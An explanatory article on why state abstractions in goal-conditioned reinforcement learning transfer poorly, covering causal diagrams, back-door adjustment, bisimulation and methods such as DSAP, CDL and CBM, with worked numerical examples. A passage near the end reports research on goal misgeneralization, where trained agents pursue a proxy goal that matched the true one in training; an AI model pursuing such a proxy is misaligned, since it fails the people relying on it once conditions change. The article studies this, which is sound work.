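# Hidden confounders and the poor transfer of state abstractions in goal-conditioned reinforcement learning

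## What are goal-conditioned learning, state abstraction and hidden confounding?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as the controller of a robot arm, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, a single agent trains on many goals. At each step, it receives a description of its surroundings and a description of the situation it should bring about. Researchers hope the agent will also achieve goals it didn't encounter in training.

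A skill that a robot learns on one task often fails to transfer to a similar task. *DSAP* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, AAAI-26, March 2026) gives a simple example. A robot learns to lift a cube by training neural networks that learn both a reduced description of the scene and a rule for choosing actions. When someone replaces the cube with a sphere, the robot fails, though to a person the task is nearly the same. Wang and colleagues suspect a hidden variable, here the object's shape, that influences both the robot's surroundings and the goal. Training with one shape would then show a link between surroundings and goal that breaks when the shape changes. They call their remedy Deconfounded State Abstraction for Policy learning, or DSAP. Judging their explanation requires some terms from reinforcement learning and causal inference.

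### The goal-conditioned decision process

The usual model of such a task is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, and a transition rule P, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action. "Markov" means that nothing earlier matters. The goal-conditioned version appears in Ding, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Variational Causal Reasoning*, and Wang and colleagues use nearly the same one. It adds a set of goals G, which are themselves states, and a reward that depends on the goal:

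r(s, g) = 1 if s = g, and 0 otherwise.

Here s is the global state, a full description of the environment at one moment, and g is the goal state. Wang and colleagues also include a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and weight a reward n steps away by γⁿ. With γ = 0.9, reaching the goal after ten steps is worth about 0.35 times as much as reaching it immediately, so the agent gains more by reaching it sooner. The agent learns a policy π(s, g), a function that takes the current state and the goal and returns an action.

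Both papers also assume a factored state, meaning that the state splits into separate components, S = S₁ × … × S_d, such as the gripper's position and the object's position, shape and colour. The assumption matters because causal arrows can only be drawn between separate variables. A camera image is not already divided into such components, and Wang and colleagues name the assumption as the key limitation of their method.

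If s must equal g in every component, a robot that has put the cube in the right place gets no reward until its arm and gripper also match the goal state. Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, measured how much this requirement hurts agents that learn from previously collected data. They attached to each goal a list of the components that must match, so that one trained model could pursue goals such as "cube here, arm anywhere". Averaged over their manipulation tasks and five learning algorithms, success rose from 24.5% to 55.0%. Training directly on the components that the benchmark scores gave 60.6%. In a maze task where the state already coincides with what the benchmark scores, the change made almost no difference (47.2% against 47.5%). So an agent can do badly at reaching goals because they specify too many components, even when no shape or environment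 has changed.

### State abstraction

A state abstraction is a function φ that maps states to a smaller set of descriptions. When φ(s) = φ(s′), a policy that sees only the description has to treat s and s′ alike. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of opening a door, a skill that does not depend on the colour of the door or the shape of the key. An abstraction that drops both features merges all the differently coloured doors into one. (Shape is a safe thing to drop there. For a gripper that has to hold a sphere it probably is not.)

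People want abstractions mainly because learning takes a lot of experience. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 possible states, but six make only 64, so an agent that keeps six visits each state far more often in the same amount of training. A smaller description also gives the agent less to be distracted by. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simulated car whose sensors pick up the colour of buildings and the kind of trees along the road, although it needs only the positions and speeds of other vehicles, the pedestrians and the traffic lights. A car that uses only the information it needs should transfer more easily from the cities where it trained to others. *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which *DSAP* builds on, also recommends abstraction as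 a way to remove information that may produce spurious correlations. The failure with the sphere is a problem for that view, since the reduced description was supposed to help with this kind of change.

Merging states can make a process lose the Markov property. Vereecken and colleagues give an example with five states, in which one action leads from the start to state 2a and another leads to state 2b. The same next action then leads from 2a to state 3, but from 2b to state 4, with a different reward. If 2a and 2b are merged, an agent in the merged state can't predict the result of that action unless it remembers its previous one. A policy that depends only on the current state description may therefore have no good action to choose.

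Deciding which features are irrelevant also requires evidence. In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman presented an early method for reusing abstractions that solved a sample of source tasks and kept every feature that mattered in at least one of them. They warned that even this cautious rule might not keep enough features to find the best policy if there were few source tasks or the target task was unusual.

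### The generalisation gap, for new goals and for new environments

Let p_train(g) be the distribution from which training goals come and p_test(g) the distribution at test time. Write J(π, g) for the reward that policy π can expect to collect when its goal is g. The generalisation gap is the average of J over training goals minus its average over test goals:

gap(π) = E[J(π, g)] for g from p_train − E[J(π, g)] for g from p_test.

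An agent that succeeds on 95% of training goals and 40% of test goals has a gap of 55 points. A small gap does not always mean that an agent performs well. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which defines the gap for changed environments as well as changed goals, points out that an agent acting at random is likely to have a gap of zero because it is equally bad everywhere. The survey therefore recommends looking at test performance first and using the gap only as a supplement.

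*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a gap between training and test performance can appear even when both sets of environments come from the same distribution, because the agent trained on too few environments and overfitted to them. The gap alone therefore isn't enough to identify its cause. Hidden confounding, if present, contributes in addition to this ordinary overfitting.

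What changes between training and test also matters. The survey uses "context" for everything that can vary from one episode to the next, which may set the reward, the transitions, the starting state or what the agent observes. A new goal in the same environment changes only the reward. For example, Ding and colleagues train a robot to pick up objects and place them to match given goals, and one of the tests raises the height of the goal while keeping the robot and the physics the same.

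In a new environment, the goal may stay the same while actions have different effects. Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) compare this to borrowing a colleague's laptop and finding that the trackpad scrolls the other way, in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*. In their benchmark, the reward is fixed, the transition rule varies with a context that the agent has to infer, and the test contexts never occur in training. If one context requires pushing left and another requires pushing right, an average of the two actions is wrong in both.

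The sphere changes both the goal, which now describes a lifted sphere, and the transitions, since a sphere rolls and meets the gripper differently. Wang and colleagues describe the problem as a shift from p_train(g) to p_test(g), yet one of their tests raises the friction of a table that the robot has to wipe, which appears to change the transition rule but not the goal. An explanation that works for one kind of change may not work for the other.

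### Causal diagrams and interventions

The causal half of the vocabulary comes largely from Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*. A causal diagram has a node for each variable and an arrow from X to Y when X directly influences Y, with no loops. The variables with arrows into X are its parents. Behind the diagram stands a structural causal model, which has one equation per variable:

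Xᵢ = fᵢ(parents of Xᵢ, εᵢ).

The term εᵢ is a random disturbance that represents everything the investigator left out. The disturbances must be independent of one another, so any omitted factor that influences two variables must be added to the diagram as its own variable, even if nobody has measured it. Such an unmeasured factor is a hidden confounder. It makes the two variables correlate even if neither causes the other.

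In Pearl's opening example, an investigator wants to know how soil fumigants affect oat yields, but farmers insist on choosing which plots to fumigate. Their choice depends on last year's eelworm population, which nobody counted. That population is related to this year's, which affects the crop. Comparing fumigated with unfumigated plots therefore mixes the effect of the fumigant with that of the worms, and more data of the same kind would not separate them.

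The investigator wants to know the result of an intervention. Pearl represents forcing X to take the value x by deleting the equation for X, replacing X with x in the other equations, and leaving them otherwise unchanged. He originally wrote this as set(X = x), but the usual notation is now do(X = x), where "do" is called the do-operator. The conditional probability P(Y | X = x) describes the cases in which X happened to be x, whereas P(Y | do(X = x)) describes what would happen if somebody made X equal to x in every case, regardless of what would otherwise have determined it.

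The two can differ when a back-door path connects X and Y. A path is any chain of arrows between two variables, whichever way they point, and a back-door path from X to Y is one that begins with an arrow into X. The simplest is X ← Z → Y. Wang and colleagues' definition instead requires an arrow pointing to Y. Under that definition, the causal arrow X → Y would itself count as a back-door path, which cannot be what they intend. They use the standard condition when they state the criterion for adjustment.

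Holding a variable fixed can block a path. If the arrows run through the variable (→ Z →) or out of it on both sides (← Z →), fixing Z blocks the path. If two arrows meet head to head (→ Z ←), the path is blocked already, and fixing Z, or anything that Z influences, can open it. So it is not true that adjusting for more variables is always safer. Pearl's back-door criterion sets out when a set of variables Z is good enough for estimating the effect of X on Y: no member of Z may be a descendant of X (a variable that X influences, directly or through others), and Z must block every back-door path from X to Y. When both conditions hold,

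P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z).

This is the adjustment formula, and using it is called back-door adjustment. It averages the success rates within each level of Z, weighting each rate by how common that level is in the whole population. The right-hand side contains no "do", so we can compute it from recorded data that include Z.

### A worked adjustment

Suppose a log records a robot's 1,000 attempts to lift objects, half of them heavy and half light. The operators used a firm grip on 80% of the heavy objects and 20% of the light ones. A firm grip succeeds on 60% of heavy objects and 90% of light ones, which sometimes shoot out when squeezed tightly.

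| Objects | Attempts | Firm grips | Successes with a firm grip | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 500 | 400 | 240 | 60% |
| Light | 500 | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 330 | 66% |

The recorded success rate of a firm grip is 66%. That is an accurate summary of the log and a poor guide to what firm grips would achieve if the robot used them on everything. Weight influences the choice of grip and also the chance of success, so there is a back-door path, grip ← weight → success. Weight is not a descendant of grip, and fixing it blocks the path. The formula then gives

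P(success | do(firm)) = 0.60 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.75.

The nine-point difference comes entirely from the weighting, because heavy objects are half of the population but four fifths of the firm grips. An experiment would show the same thing. If the operators had tossed a coin to choose each grip, about 250 firm grips would have gone to each kind of object, with 150 and 225 successes, which is 375 out of 500, or 75%. Tossing a coin removes the arrow from weight to grip, and the do-operator represents the same change mathematically.

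The calculation is impossible if the log does not record weight. For firm grips, the log then shows only 330 successes in 500 attempts, and the same count could arise if weight made no difference and a firm grip worked 66% of the time on any object. Intervening to use a firm grip every time would succeed 75% of the time in the original example and 66% in this alternative. Since both would produce the same records, logging more grips and successes would not distinguish them.

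The correct figure of 75% applies only when half of the objects are heavy. In a warehouse where nine in ten are heavy, a firm grip will succeed on 0.60 × 0.9 + 0.90 × 0.1 = 63% of them, even with no confounding left to remove. Adjustment estimates the result of an intervention in a given population, while the generalisation gap concerns a move from one population to another, so a method that deals with the first does not necessarily deal with the second.

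The formula also requires overlap, because averaging over heavy and light objects takes data on firm grips for both. The University of Oxford's *Chapter 9 Causal assumptions* defines this as a probability of treatment strictly between 0 and 1 for practically every combination of the other variables. In the log above, the probability of a firm grip is 0.8 for heavy objects and 0.2 for light ones, so the condition holds. If the operators had never gripped a light object firmly, the log would not provide the 90% success rate for those grips. The true answer could then be anywhere from 30%, if firm grips always fail on light objects, to 80%, if they always succeed.

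Estimates are also unreliable when the probability is close to 0 or 1. If only 1% of the light objects were gripped firmly, five attempts would determine half of the answer, and one more failure among them would move the estimate by ten points. The Oxford notes therefore also give a stricter version of the condition, which keeps the probability a fixed distance from 0 and 1. Hwang, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *On Positivity Condition for Causal Inference*, observe that the data do not meet the condition in many settings, and look for cases in which a causal effect can be computed without it.

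Shape in the lifting task is a worse problem than a table row with few attempts. If every training object is a cube, the log contains no attempts on spheres with any grip, and the formula gives spheres a weight of zero. The adjusted figure would be right for cubes, but an estimate for spheres requires either lifting some or assuming something about how they resemble cubes.

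## Which state features can safely be discarded, and for which goals?

Suppose a robot arm works at a table with one block and one lamp, and a full description of the scene consists of the gripper's position (ten possible values), the block's position (ten), the block's shape (cube or sphere) and the lamp (on or off). There are then 10 × 10 × 2 × 2 = 400 global states. Leaving out the lamp halves the number, and leaving out the shape halves it again. The lamp has no effect on where the block can go, so a robot that only moves blocks loses nothing without it. Shape determines which grip will hold, so the robot would do worse without that information. Extending this to other tasks requires a general definition of "loses nothing". Researchers have proposed several, which differ in how many states they allow an agent to merge.

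### What a merger has to preserve

A type of abstraction can be defined by the test two states must pass before an agent may treat them as one. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) traces this framework to Li, Walsh and Littman, who in 2006 sorted the existing proposals into five classes. Most of the classes refer to Q(s, a), the discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy. Q* is the same quantity for an optimal policy, and Q-learning estimates it from experience. Walsh and colleagues summarise what each class guarantees.

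| Two states may merge if they share | Does planning with merged states find an optimal policy? | Does Q-learning with merged states? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions, for every action | Yes | Yes |
| Q for every action, under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| Q* for every action | Yes | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes | Yes, though the estimates may not converge unless the agent's behaviour is fixed |
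| The best action | Not always | Not always |

Each test is weaker than the one above it and allows at least as much merging. The weaker tests transfer less well because they preserve a summary of the environment and the goal together. In a corridor of five squares with the goal on square 5, the best action is "right" on squares 1 to 4, so the last test lets the agent merge all four. When the goal moves to square 3, the agent has to go left from square 4 and right from square 1, which it can't do if those squares are merged. The other tests keep the squares separate because each square's value depends on its distance from the goal.

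States with equal values can also differ in ways that matter for a new task. With γ = 0.9, a state that gives a reward of 0.9 immediately has the same value as a state that gives a reward of 1 one step later, so the two can be merged if only their values are compared. If a new task doubles the later reward, the first state's value is still 0.9, but the second's is 1.8. Comparing rewards and transitions would have kept the states separate.

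Walsh and colleagues demonstrate the trade-off in a grid world whose state has two coordinates, X and Y, plus a colour and a counter. The agent can advance the colour, but incurs a penalty that depends on the current colour. The test on Q* keeps X, Y and the colour, because it preserves the value of every action, including those a good agent would never choose. The test on the best action and its value keeps X and Y. The test on the best action alone keeps only X, and planning with X alone in a new grid of the same family gives a suboptimal policy. An abstraction used for planning must therefore preserve at least the best action and its value, which is safe provided that the new task comes from the same distribution as a large number of old ones.

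Neural networks merge states even when no one has chosen a criterion for merging them. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) suggests treating a network's internal features as a state abstraction and its remaining layers as an estimate of value. If the network learns only to predict values for the training goals, nothing in its training requires it to distinguish states that have the same values for those goals.

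### Bisimulation and its learned version

The strictest test in the table goes by the name of bisimulation. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, illustrate it with a robot that washes dishes. New wallpaper in the kitchen changes nothing that matters to the task, so two states that differ only in wallpaper can count as one. Formally, a bisimulation sorts states into classes such that, for any two states s₁ and s₂ in the same class and every action a,

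R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a), and P(G | s₁, a) = P(G | s₂, a) for every class G.

R is the reward and P(G | s, a) is the probability that the next state falls in class G. Because the second condition refers to the classes themselves, two states belong to different classes even if the difference between them affects rewards only twenty steps later.

In the table example, when the goal is to lift the block, the lamp passes this test but the block's shape does not. Suppose a pinching grip lifts cubes 90% of the time and spheres 20% of the time, while a cupping grip lifts cubes 50% of the time and spheres 80% of the time. The same action then leads to the class "block lifted" with different probabilities depending on the block's shape.

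An agent that merges the two shapes anyway needs some transition probabilities for the merged state. Vereecken and colleagues write these probabilities as a weighted average over the original states, and point out that different weights give different decision processes. Under a bisimulation the weights make no difference, because all members of a class agree. For shape they matter a great deal:

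| Blocks in training | Pinch succeeds | Cup succeeds | Grip the agent learns | Its success on spheres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half cubes, half spheres | 55% | 65% | Cup | 80% |
| Only cubes | 90% | 50% | Pinch | 20% |

An agent that could see the shape would pinch cubes and cup spheres, and would succeed on 85% of an even mixture of the two. In the second row, an abstraction that omits shape meets both bisimulation conditions for every pair of states that occurs in training, so it is valid for a world with only cubes.

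Exact equality is also a demanding condition. As Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, observe, exact abstractions offer no savings where no two situations are exactly alike. A bisimulation metric therefore measures how differently two states behave. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, start from this form:

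d(sᵢ, sⱼ) = maxₐ { (1 − c)·|R(sᵢ, a) − R(sⱼ, a)| + c·W(P(· | sᵢ, a), P(· | sⱼ, a)) }.

The constant c, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the future. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move between states to turn one distribution into the other, where the distance from s to s′ is d(s, s′). With c = 0.9, two states that give rewards of 1 and 0.8 and then lead to the same place are 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 apart. Two earlier states with equal rewards, each leading with certainty to one of these, are 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 apart.

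Their method, deep bisimulation for control (DBC), learns this distance from camera images. An encoder, a neural network, turns each image into a list of numbers z. For pairs of recorded steps i and j, training reduces

( ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖₁ − |rᵢ − rⱼ| − γ·W₂(P̂(· | zᵢ, aᵢ), P̂(· | zⱼ, aⱼ)) )².

The first term is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists, P̂ is a learned model that predicts the next list, and W₂ is a version of the Wasserstein distance that is easy to compute. The encoder doesn't have to reproduce the image, so it can leave out clouds and buildings. To make the computation feasible, DBC compares states only under the actions that the current policy took, instead of taking the maximum over all actions. It therefore ignores differences that appear only under other actions.

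According to the theory behind DBC, merging states within a distance ε changes the optimal value by at most 2ε / ((1 − γ)(1 − c)). This bound is loose. With γ = c = 0.9 it equals 200ε, while rewards between 0 and 1 have a discounted sum of at most 10, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.05, a twentieth of the largest possible distance.

### Keeping the causes of the reward

When the state consists of separate variables, we can choose which variables to keep instead of which states to merge. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues do this using a transition graph, with arrows from the variables and the action at one step to the variables at the next. They prove that an abstraction that keeps every causal ancestor of the reward and drops all other variables is a bisimulation.

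For the goal of lifting the block, the reward depends on the block's position. The block's next position depends on its current position, its shape, the gripper's position and the action. The block's position, its shape and the gripper's position are the reward's ancestors among the state variables, and no chain of arrows leads from the lamp to the reward. Keeping only the reward's direct causes would not be enough. In CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the reward depends on the cart's position and the pole's angle, but predicting future rewards also requires their velocities.

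The proof checks the two conditions of a bisimulation. Call the set of ancestors S. It includes every variable on which the reward directly depends, so two states that agree on S earn the same reward. It also includes the parents of all its members, because a cause of an ancestor is itself an ancestor. The next values of the variables in S therefore depend only on their current values and the action. Summing over all possible next values of the dropped variables gives a factor of 1, which leaves

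P(x′_S | x, a) = f(x_S, a, x′_S),

where x_S stands for the part of state x that the agent keeps. Two states that agree on S thus lead to each class with the same probability. Without shape, the set would no longer contain all the parents of its members, and this step would fail.

The theorem requires three assumptions. Each observation must belong to exactly one underlying state, so that the agent could in principle work out the state from what it sees. Variables may influence one another only from one step to the next, never within a step. Finally, each environment must differ from the others through an intervention on a single variable, and *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* adds in its appendix that this variable must lie outside the ancestors. A family of environments that differ only in what the agent observes, and share the underlying states and dynamics, is a block MDP.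 (The "block" refers to a block of observations.)

New wallpaper or a moved camera satisfies the third assumption. A table with more friction violates it if friction changes how the objects that determine the reward move, and the guarantee then no longer holds even if the agent has kept the right variables. Replacing cubes with spheres is a less severe change if shape is a recorded variable, because the rule connecting shape, grip and result stays the same. The abstraction remains valid in the sense that it contains enough information for a good policy, but an agent trained on cubes would still have to learn how to grip a sphere.

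To find the ancestors, Zhang, Lyle and colleagues search for the direct causes of the reward, then for the causes of those, and continue until they find no new variables. At each stage they look for variables whose predictions hold in all the training environments. In a small test with three variables, the search correctly left out the third, and predictions from the other two stayed exact when the researchers set the third to new values. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables, and this version of the search assumes linear relationships. The search also needs the variables to vary during training. The researchers prove that when a variable has the same value throughout training, as shape does when every block is a cube, an abstraction can pass in every training environment and fail in a new one.

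### Irrelevant for which goals?

The set of ancestors depends on the reward, and in goal-conditioned learning each goal has its own reward. If every component of the state has to match the goal, the robot can't discard even the lamp's state. The lamp becomes irrelevant only if the goal doesn't specify its state, as in "block at position 7, lamp on or off".

If the goals concern only the block, the robot can ignore whether the lamp is on and work with 200 states. For the goal "lamp on", it can ignore the block's position as long as the block can't get in the way of the switch. That leaves the lamp and the gripper's position, which is 20 states. For "block at position 7 with the lamp on", it needs all 400 states.

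Zhang, McAllister and colleagues describe the same limit for DBC. An encoder trained on a reward for walking should also work for running, because both rewards depend on forward speed and its causes. It should not work for picking up objects, because it will have learned to leave objects out of its representation. The researchers tested only transfer to related tasks, and found that an encoder trained on walking did support learning to stand and to run.

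One approach is to choose state variables without reference to any goal. *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) introduces CDL, a method that does this by keeping only two kinds of variables. Controllable variables are those the agent's actions can change, directly or through other variables. Action-relevant variables are outside the agent's control but influence controllable ones, like an obstacle that may block a door. CDL drops the rest, such as a clock on the wall.

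CDL finds the arrows by prediction. It compares a model that predicts a variable's next value from the action and the whole state with a model that lacks one current variable i:

E[ log p(next sⱼ | a, s) − log p(next sⱼ | a, s without sᵢ) ].

CDL draws an arrow from sᵢ to sⱼ at the next time step if this quantity exceeds a threshold. The quantity is zero for a shape that never varies, so CDL would draw no arrow from shape to anything.

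*Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* introduces Causal Bisimulation Modeling (CBM). It learns one causal model of the environment for all tasks and applies the same kind of comparison to each task's reward. CBM then keeps only the ancestors of that reward. If both methods had the correct graph, they would treat the table as follows, with a clock added and the lamp's switch within the robot's reach:

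| Variable | CDL, any goal | CBM, goals about the block | CBM, goals about the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper position | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| Block position | Keeps | Keeps | Drops |
| Block shape | Keeps | Keeps | Drops |
| Lamp | Keeps | Drops | Keeps |
| Clock | Drops | Drops | Drops |

With CDL, a robot that has learned to move the block can learn the lamp task without changing its description of the scene, but every policy has to handle variables its own goal doesn't require. *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* reports a test that replaced task-irrelevant variables with random noise. Policies using CBM's abstraction performed about as well as before, while those using CDL's did worse because CDL had kept some of the variables replaced by noise. The test changed only irrelevant variables, so it doesn't show how either method would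 perform with a new shape.

CDL also can't serve a goal that depends on a variable it dropped. The CBM paper gives the example of a self-driving car, which can't influence a traffic light and so would drop it from its state description. Wang, Xiao and colleagues accept this limitation. They argue that a reward could depend on any variable, so no method can discard variables and still solve every possible task. They judge that rewards which depend on action-irrelevant variables are fairly uncommon in practice, which seems reasonable for clocks but less so for traffic lights.

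CBM avoids this problem by learning a new reward model for each task, but until the agent has experience with the task's reward, it has no evidence that the lamp matters. The policy it learned for moving blocks doesn't help with the lamp either, because the lamp was never among its inputs. The graph also has to be right. In the CBM experiments, one type of prediction model correctly classified only 53% of the variables as relevant or irrelevant to picking up a block, while the type that CBM uses correctly classified 96%.

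### Abstracting over states and goals together

If each of the 400 states can be a goal, learning a separate abstraction for each goal would mean learning 400 of them, and none would cover a goal the agent hadn't encountered. *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Hansen-Estruch, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) instead merges state-goal pairs. Two pairs (sᵢ, gᵢ) and (sⱼ, gⱼ) are equivalent if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to each class of equivalent pairs with the same probability.

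This allows some merging even when the goal specifies everything. If the robot has a switch that toggles the lamp, "lamp off, should be off" and "lamp on, should be on" are the same problem, and so are the two cases in which the lamp is in the wrong state. The abstraction only has to preserve whether the lamp matches the goal. This does not work for shape, because lifting a cube and lifting a sphere take different grips.

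There are 400 × 400 = 160,000 pairs, however, and an encoder φ(s, g) that learns from pairs does not extend well to new combinations. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues therefore train a second encoder ψ for single states, such that

ψ(g) − ψ(s) = φ(s, g).

The difference between goal and state represents the task, and adding it to another state gives an analogous goal for that state. In the researchers' illustration, the robot should do to a radish what it did to a carrot. On a simulated task of moving a drawer, the bisimulation method succeeded in 53% of attempts, against 27% with only a pair encoder. When the robot had to infer its goal from an example with a different drawer or background, the method succeeded in 40%, and the next best in 28%. On a task with a button and two drawers, an encoder that learned by reconstructing images did better (52% against 44%), but with a video playing in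 the background it fell to 12% and the bisimulation method to 32%. The researchers describe the test environments as unseen but from the training distribution, so these results concern new combinations of familiar features.

They also prove that if every state can serve as a goal, and the agent visits everything often enough, ψ contains enough information to learn an optimal policy for any reward that depends only on the state. This guarantee leaves nothing to discard, because for any two different states, some reward is 1 in one and 0 in the other. ψ therefore has to keep every pair of states distinct, though it can still place similar states close together, which may help learning.

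*Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation* (Abbasfar, Azimmohseni and Rohban, 2026) defines relevance by short skills rather than final goals. A kitchen robot should be able to move a kettle whether the microwave door is open or closed. If it learned the skill with the door closed, an open door may disrupt its behaviour even though the door is irrelevant to the kettle. The method therefore gives each skill only a description in which states with similar dynamics lie close together. A few skills can serve many goals once a planner combines them; in a maze, moving in four directions is enough to reach any goal. After training in a single maze, the method transferred to new layouts better than existing methods for learning from recorded data, but the robot moved in the same way in the new mazes and only the walls were rearranged.

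### Mergers that depend on values or on history

Dropping a variable removes it from every state, even if it is irrelevant in only some. In the table task, for example, shape stops mattering only once the block has reached its target and the task is over. In *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes*, Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues (2026) instead merge states according to the values of their variables. They choose one property, such as an electric taxi running out of battery, and look for minimal sets of conditions that guarantee a given outcome, such as a battery level of at least 2. They then merge states that share the same causes. The method must first analyse the whole decision process, which takes a lot of computation, since even a taxi on a 10 × 10 grid has about 8,200 states. Causes found in small models often carried over to larger ones, so solving a small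 grid may be enough. The abstraction still depends on the chosen property, and one built for battery safety may not keep the information the taxi needs to deliver its passenger.

A merger that fails the bisimulation test can also leave useful information in the agent's history. If half the blocks are spheres and the robot can't see shape, its first pinch succeeds 55% of the time. After a pinch slips, the block is a sphere with probability 8/9, so a second pinch succeeds only 28% of the time, compared with 77% for cupping. The merged process isn't Markov, but a robot that remembers its last attempt can switch to cupping. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) proves that near-optimal behaviour is sometimes possible even when the merged process depends on history, and that dropping the Markov requirement allows more merging.

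Vereecken and colleagues, in work done from 2018 to 2021 and posted in April 2026, describe a state by the predicted outcomes of the agent's actions. They prove that policies transfer optimally between tasks in which reacting to the state brings no advantage over a plan fixed in advance. These policies transfer only to states in the new task whose descriptions also occurred in the old one. For example, a sphere that slips out of a pinching grip would have a description that never occurred with cubes, so a policy learned on cubes would have no action for it.

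Schmidt and colleagues also test alternatives to averaging over merged states, including recording the range of possible transition probabilities and letting an imaginary opponent choose which of the original states the agent is in. The opponent version performed best in their experiments. In the table example, this version would make the robot cup every block, because cupping succeeds at least 50% of the time and pinching might succeed only 20% of the time. The robot is this cautious only if the model includes a sphere. If every block in the model is a cube, the range for pinching is 90% to 90%, and the robot pinches.

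## How can a feature the agent needs come to look irrelevant in training?

Wang and colleagues hypothesise that the generalisation gap arises "in part" from hidden variables that influence both the scene and the goal.

### The DSAP diagram

Their causal diagram contains the global state s, the goal g, the abstracted state (the reduced description that the policy receives), the action a and a hidden variable z. Arrows run from s to the abstracted state and from there to a, because the policy acts on the description. Another arrow runs from g to a, because the policy also reads the goal. The hidden variable has arrows into both s and g, which creates the path

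s ← z → g → a.

This path begins with an arrow into s, so it is a back-door path from the state to the action. It allows an action to correlate with a feature of the state even if the policy never uses that feature. (Whether this is confounding in the strict sense is a separate question.)

In Wang and colleagues' illustration, z is the object's shape. Shape affects the state because the object is part of the scene, and it affects the goal because the goal describes the same object after the robot has lifted it. If a sphere replaces the cube used in training, both inputs to the policy change, and neither resembles the training data.

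The illustration doesn't show how a correlation could mislead the agent during training, because if every training object is a cube, shape doesn't vary and so can't correlate with anything. The shapes in the scene and the goal would correlate if the training and test episodes were pooled, since cube scenes come with cube goals and sphere scenes with sphere goals, but the agent learns only from the training episodes. This correlation can affect what the agent learns only if the hidden variable takes at least two values in training.

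### A hidden supplier

Suppose a robot moves blocks to a red or a blue tray, and the goal names the tray's colour. Two suppliers send the orders. One sends cubes and always asks for the red tray, while the other sends spheres and always asks for the blue one. The robot sees the block's shape and the goal colour, but not which supplier sent the order. A flat grip always lifts cubes and never spheres, and a round grip does the reverse.

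The robot must read the colour anyway to find the right tray. It can also use the colour to choose its grip, flat for red and round for blue, and succeed every time without using the shape. A policy that chooses the grip by shape also succeeds every time, so training gives no reason to prefer it. If the suppliers later start asking for either tray at random, the policy that chooses the grip by colour will be right only half the time.

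An imperfect correlation can also cause this. If colour and shape match in 95% of training orders, the policy that ignores shape succeeds on 95% of them.

| Orders in which colour and shape match in training | Training success using shape | Training success using colour instead | Gain from using shape | Success using colour once the two are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 50% |
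| 95% | 100% | 95% | 5 points | 50% |
| 75% | 100% | 75% | 25 points | 50% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 50 points | 50% |

A policy that uses only colour succeeds 95% of the time in training and 50% afterwards, while a policy that uses both colour and shape succeeds 100% of the time in both cases. If the training objective subtracts 0.06 from the success rate for each feature used, the policy that uses both scores 1.00 − 0.12 = 0.88, and the policy that uses only colour scores 0.95 − 0.06 = 0.89. Training therefore favours the colour-only policy, despite its generalisation gap of 45 points.

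An agent can learn to ignore a feature it needs even without an explicit penalty, because training rarely finds the very best policy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves this more generally for agents that pursue a proxy goal, a wrong goal that usually calls for the same behaviour as the right one. Suppose that the two goals call for different behaviour in a fraction α of training environments, that the total reward lies between 0 and 1, and that training stops at some policy whose average reward is within ε of the best. A policy that always follows the proxy loses at most 1 in a fraction α of environments, so it loses at most α on average. If α ≤ ε, training may therefore stop at that policy. With the blocks, α is 0.05, so an agent whose training stops at 95% success may never learn to use shape.

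The theorem shows that this outcome is possible. To see when it happens, the researchers trained agents in three kinds of maze and varied how often the proxy differed from the true goal. In one, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner. Agents trained on a fixed mixture of mazes kept heading for the corner until about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. The threshold was also about 10% in a maze with keys and chests, but in the third kind, where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, 1% was enough. A 5% mismatch between colour and shape lies inside this range, so we can't tell from the arithmetic alone whether a particular agent would drop shape.

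It also matters what the agent is learning to predict. A model of the environment that predicts whether a grip will lift the block doesn't receive the goal, so it can't use the tray's colour in place of the shape. As long as the robot sometimes tries the wrong grip, including the shape improves the model's predictions, and a method such as CDL would keep the shape. If the robot always uses the right grip, every lift succeeds, and the shape looks irrelevant because the model can predict success without it.

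### Three routes to the same failure

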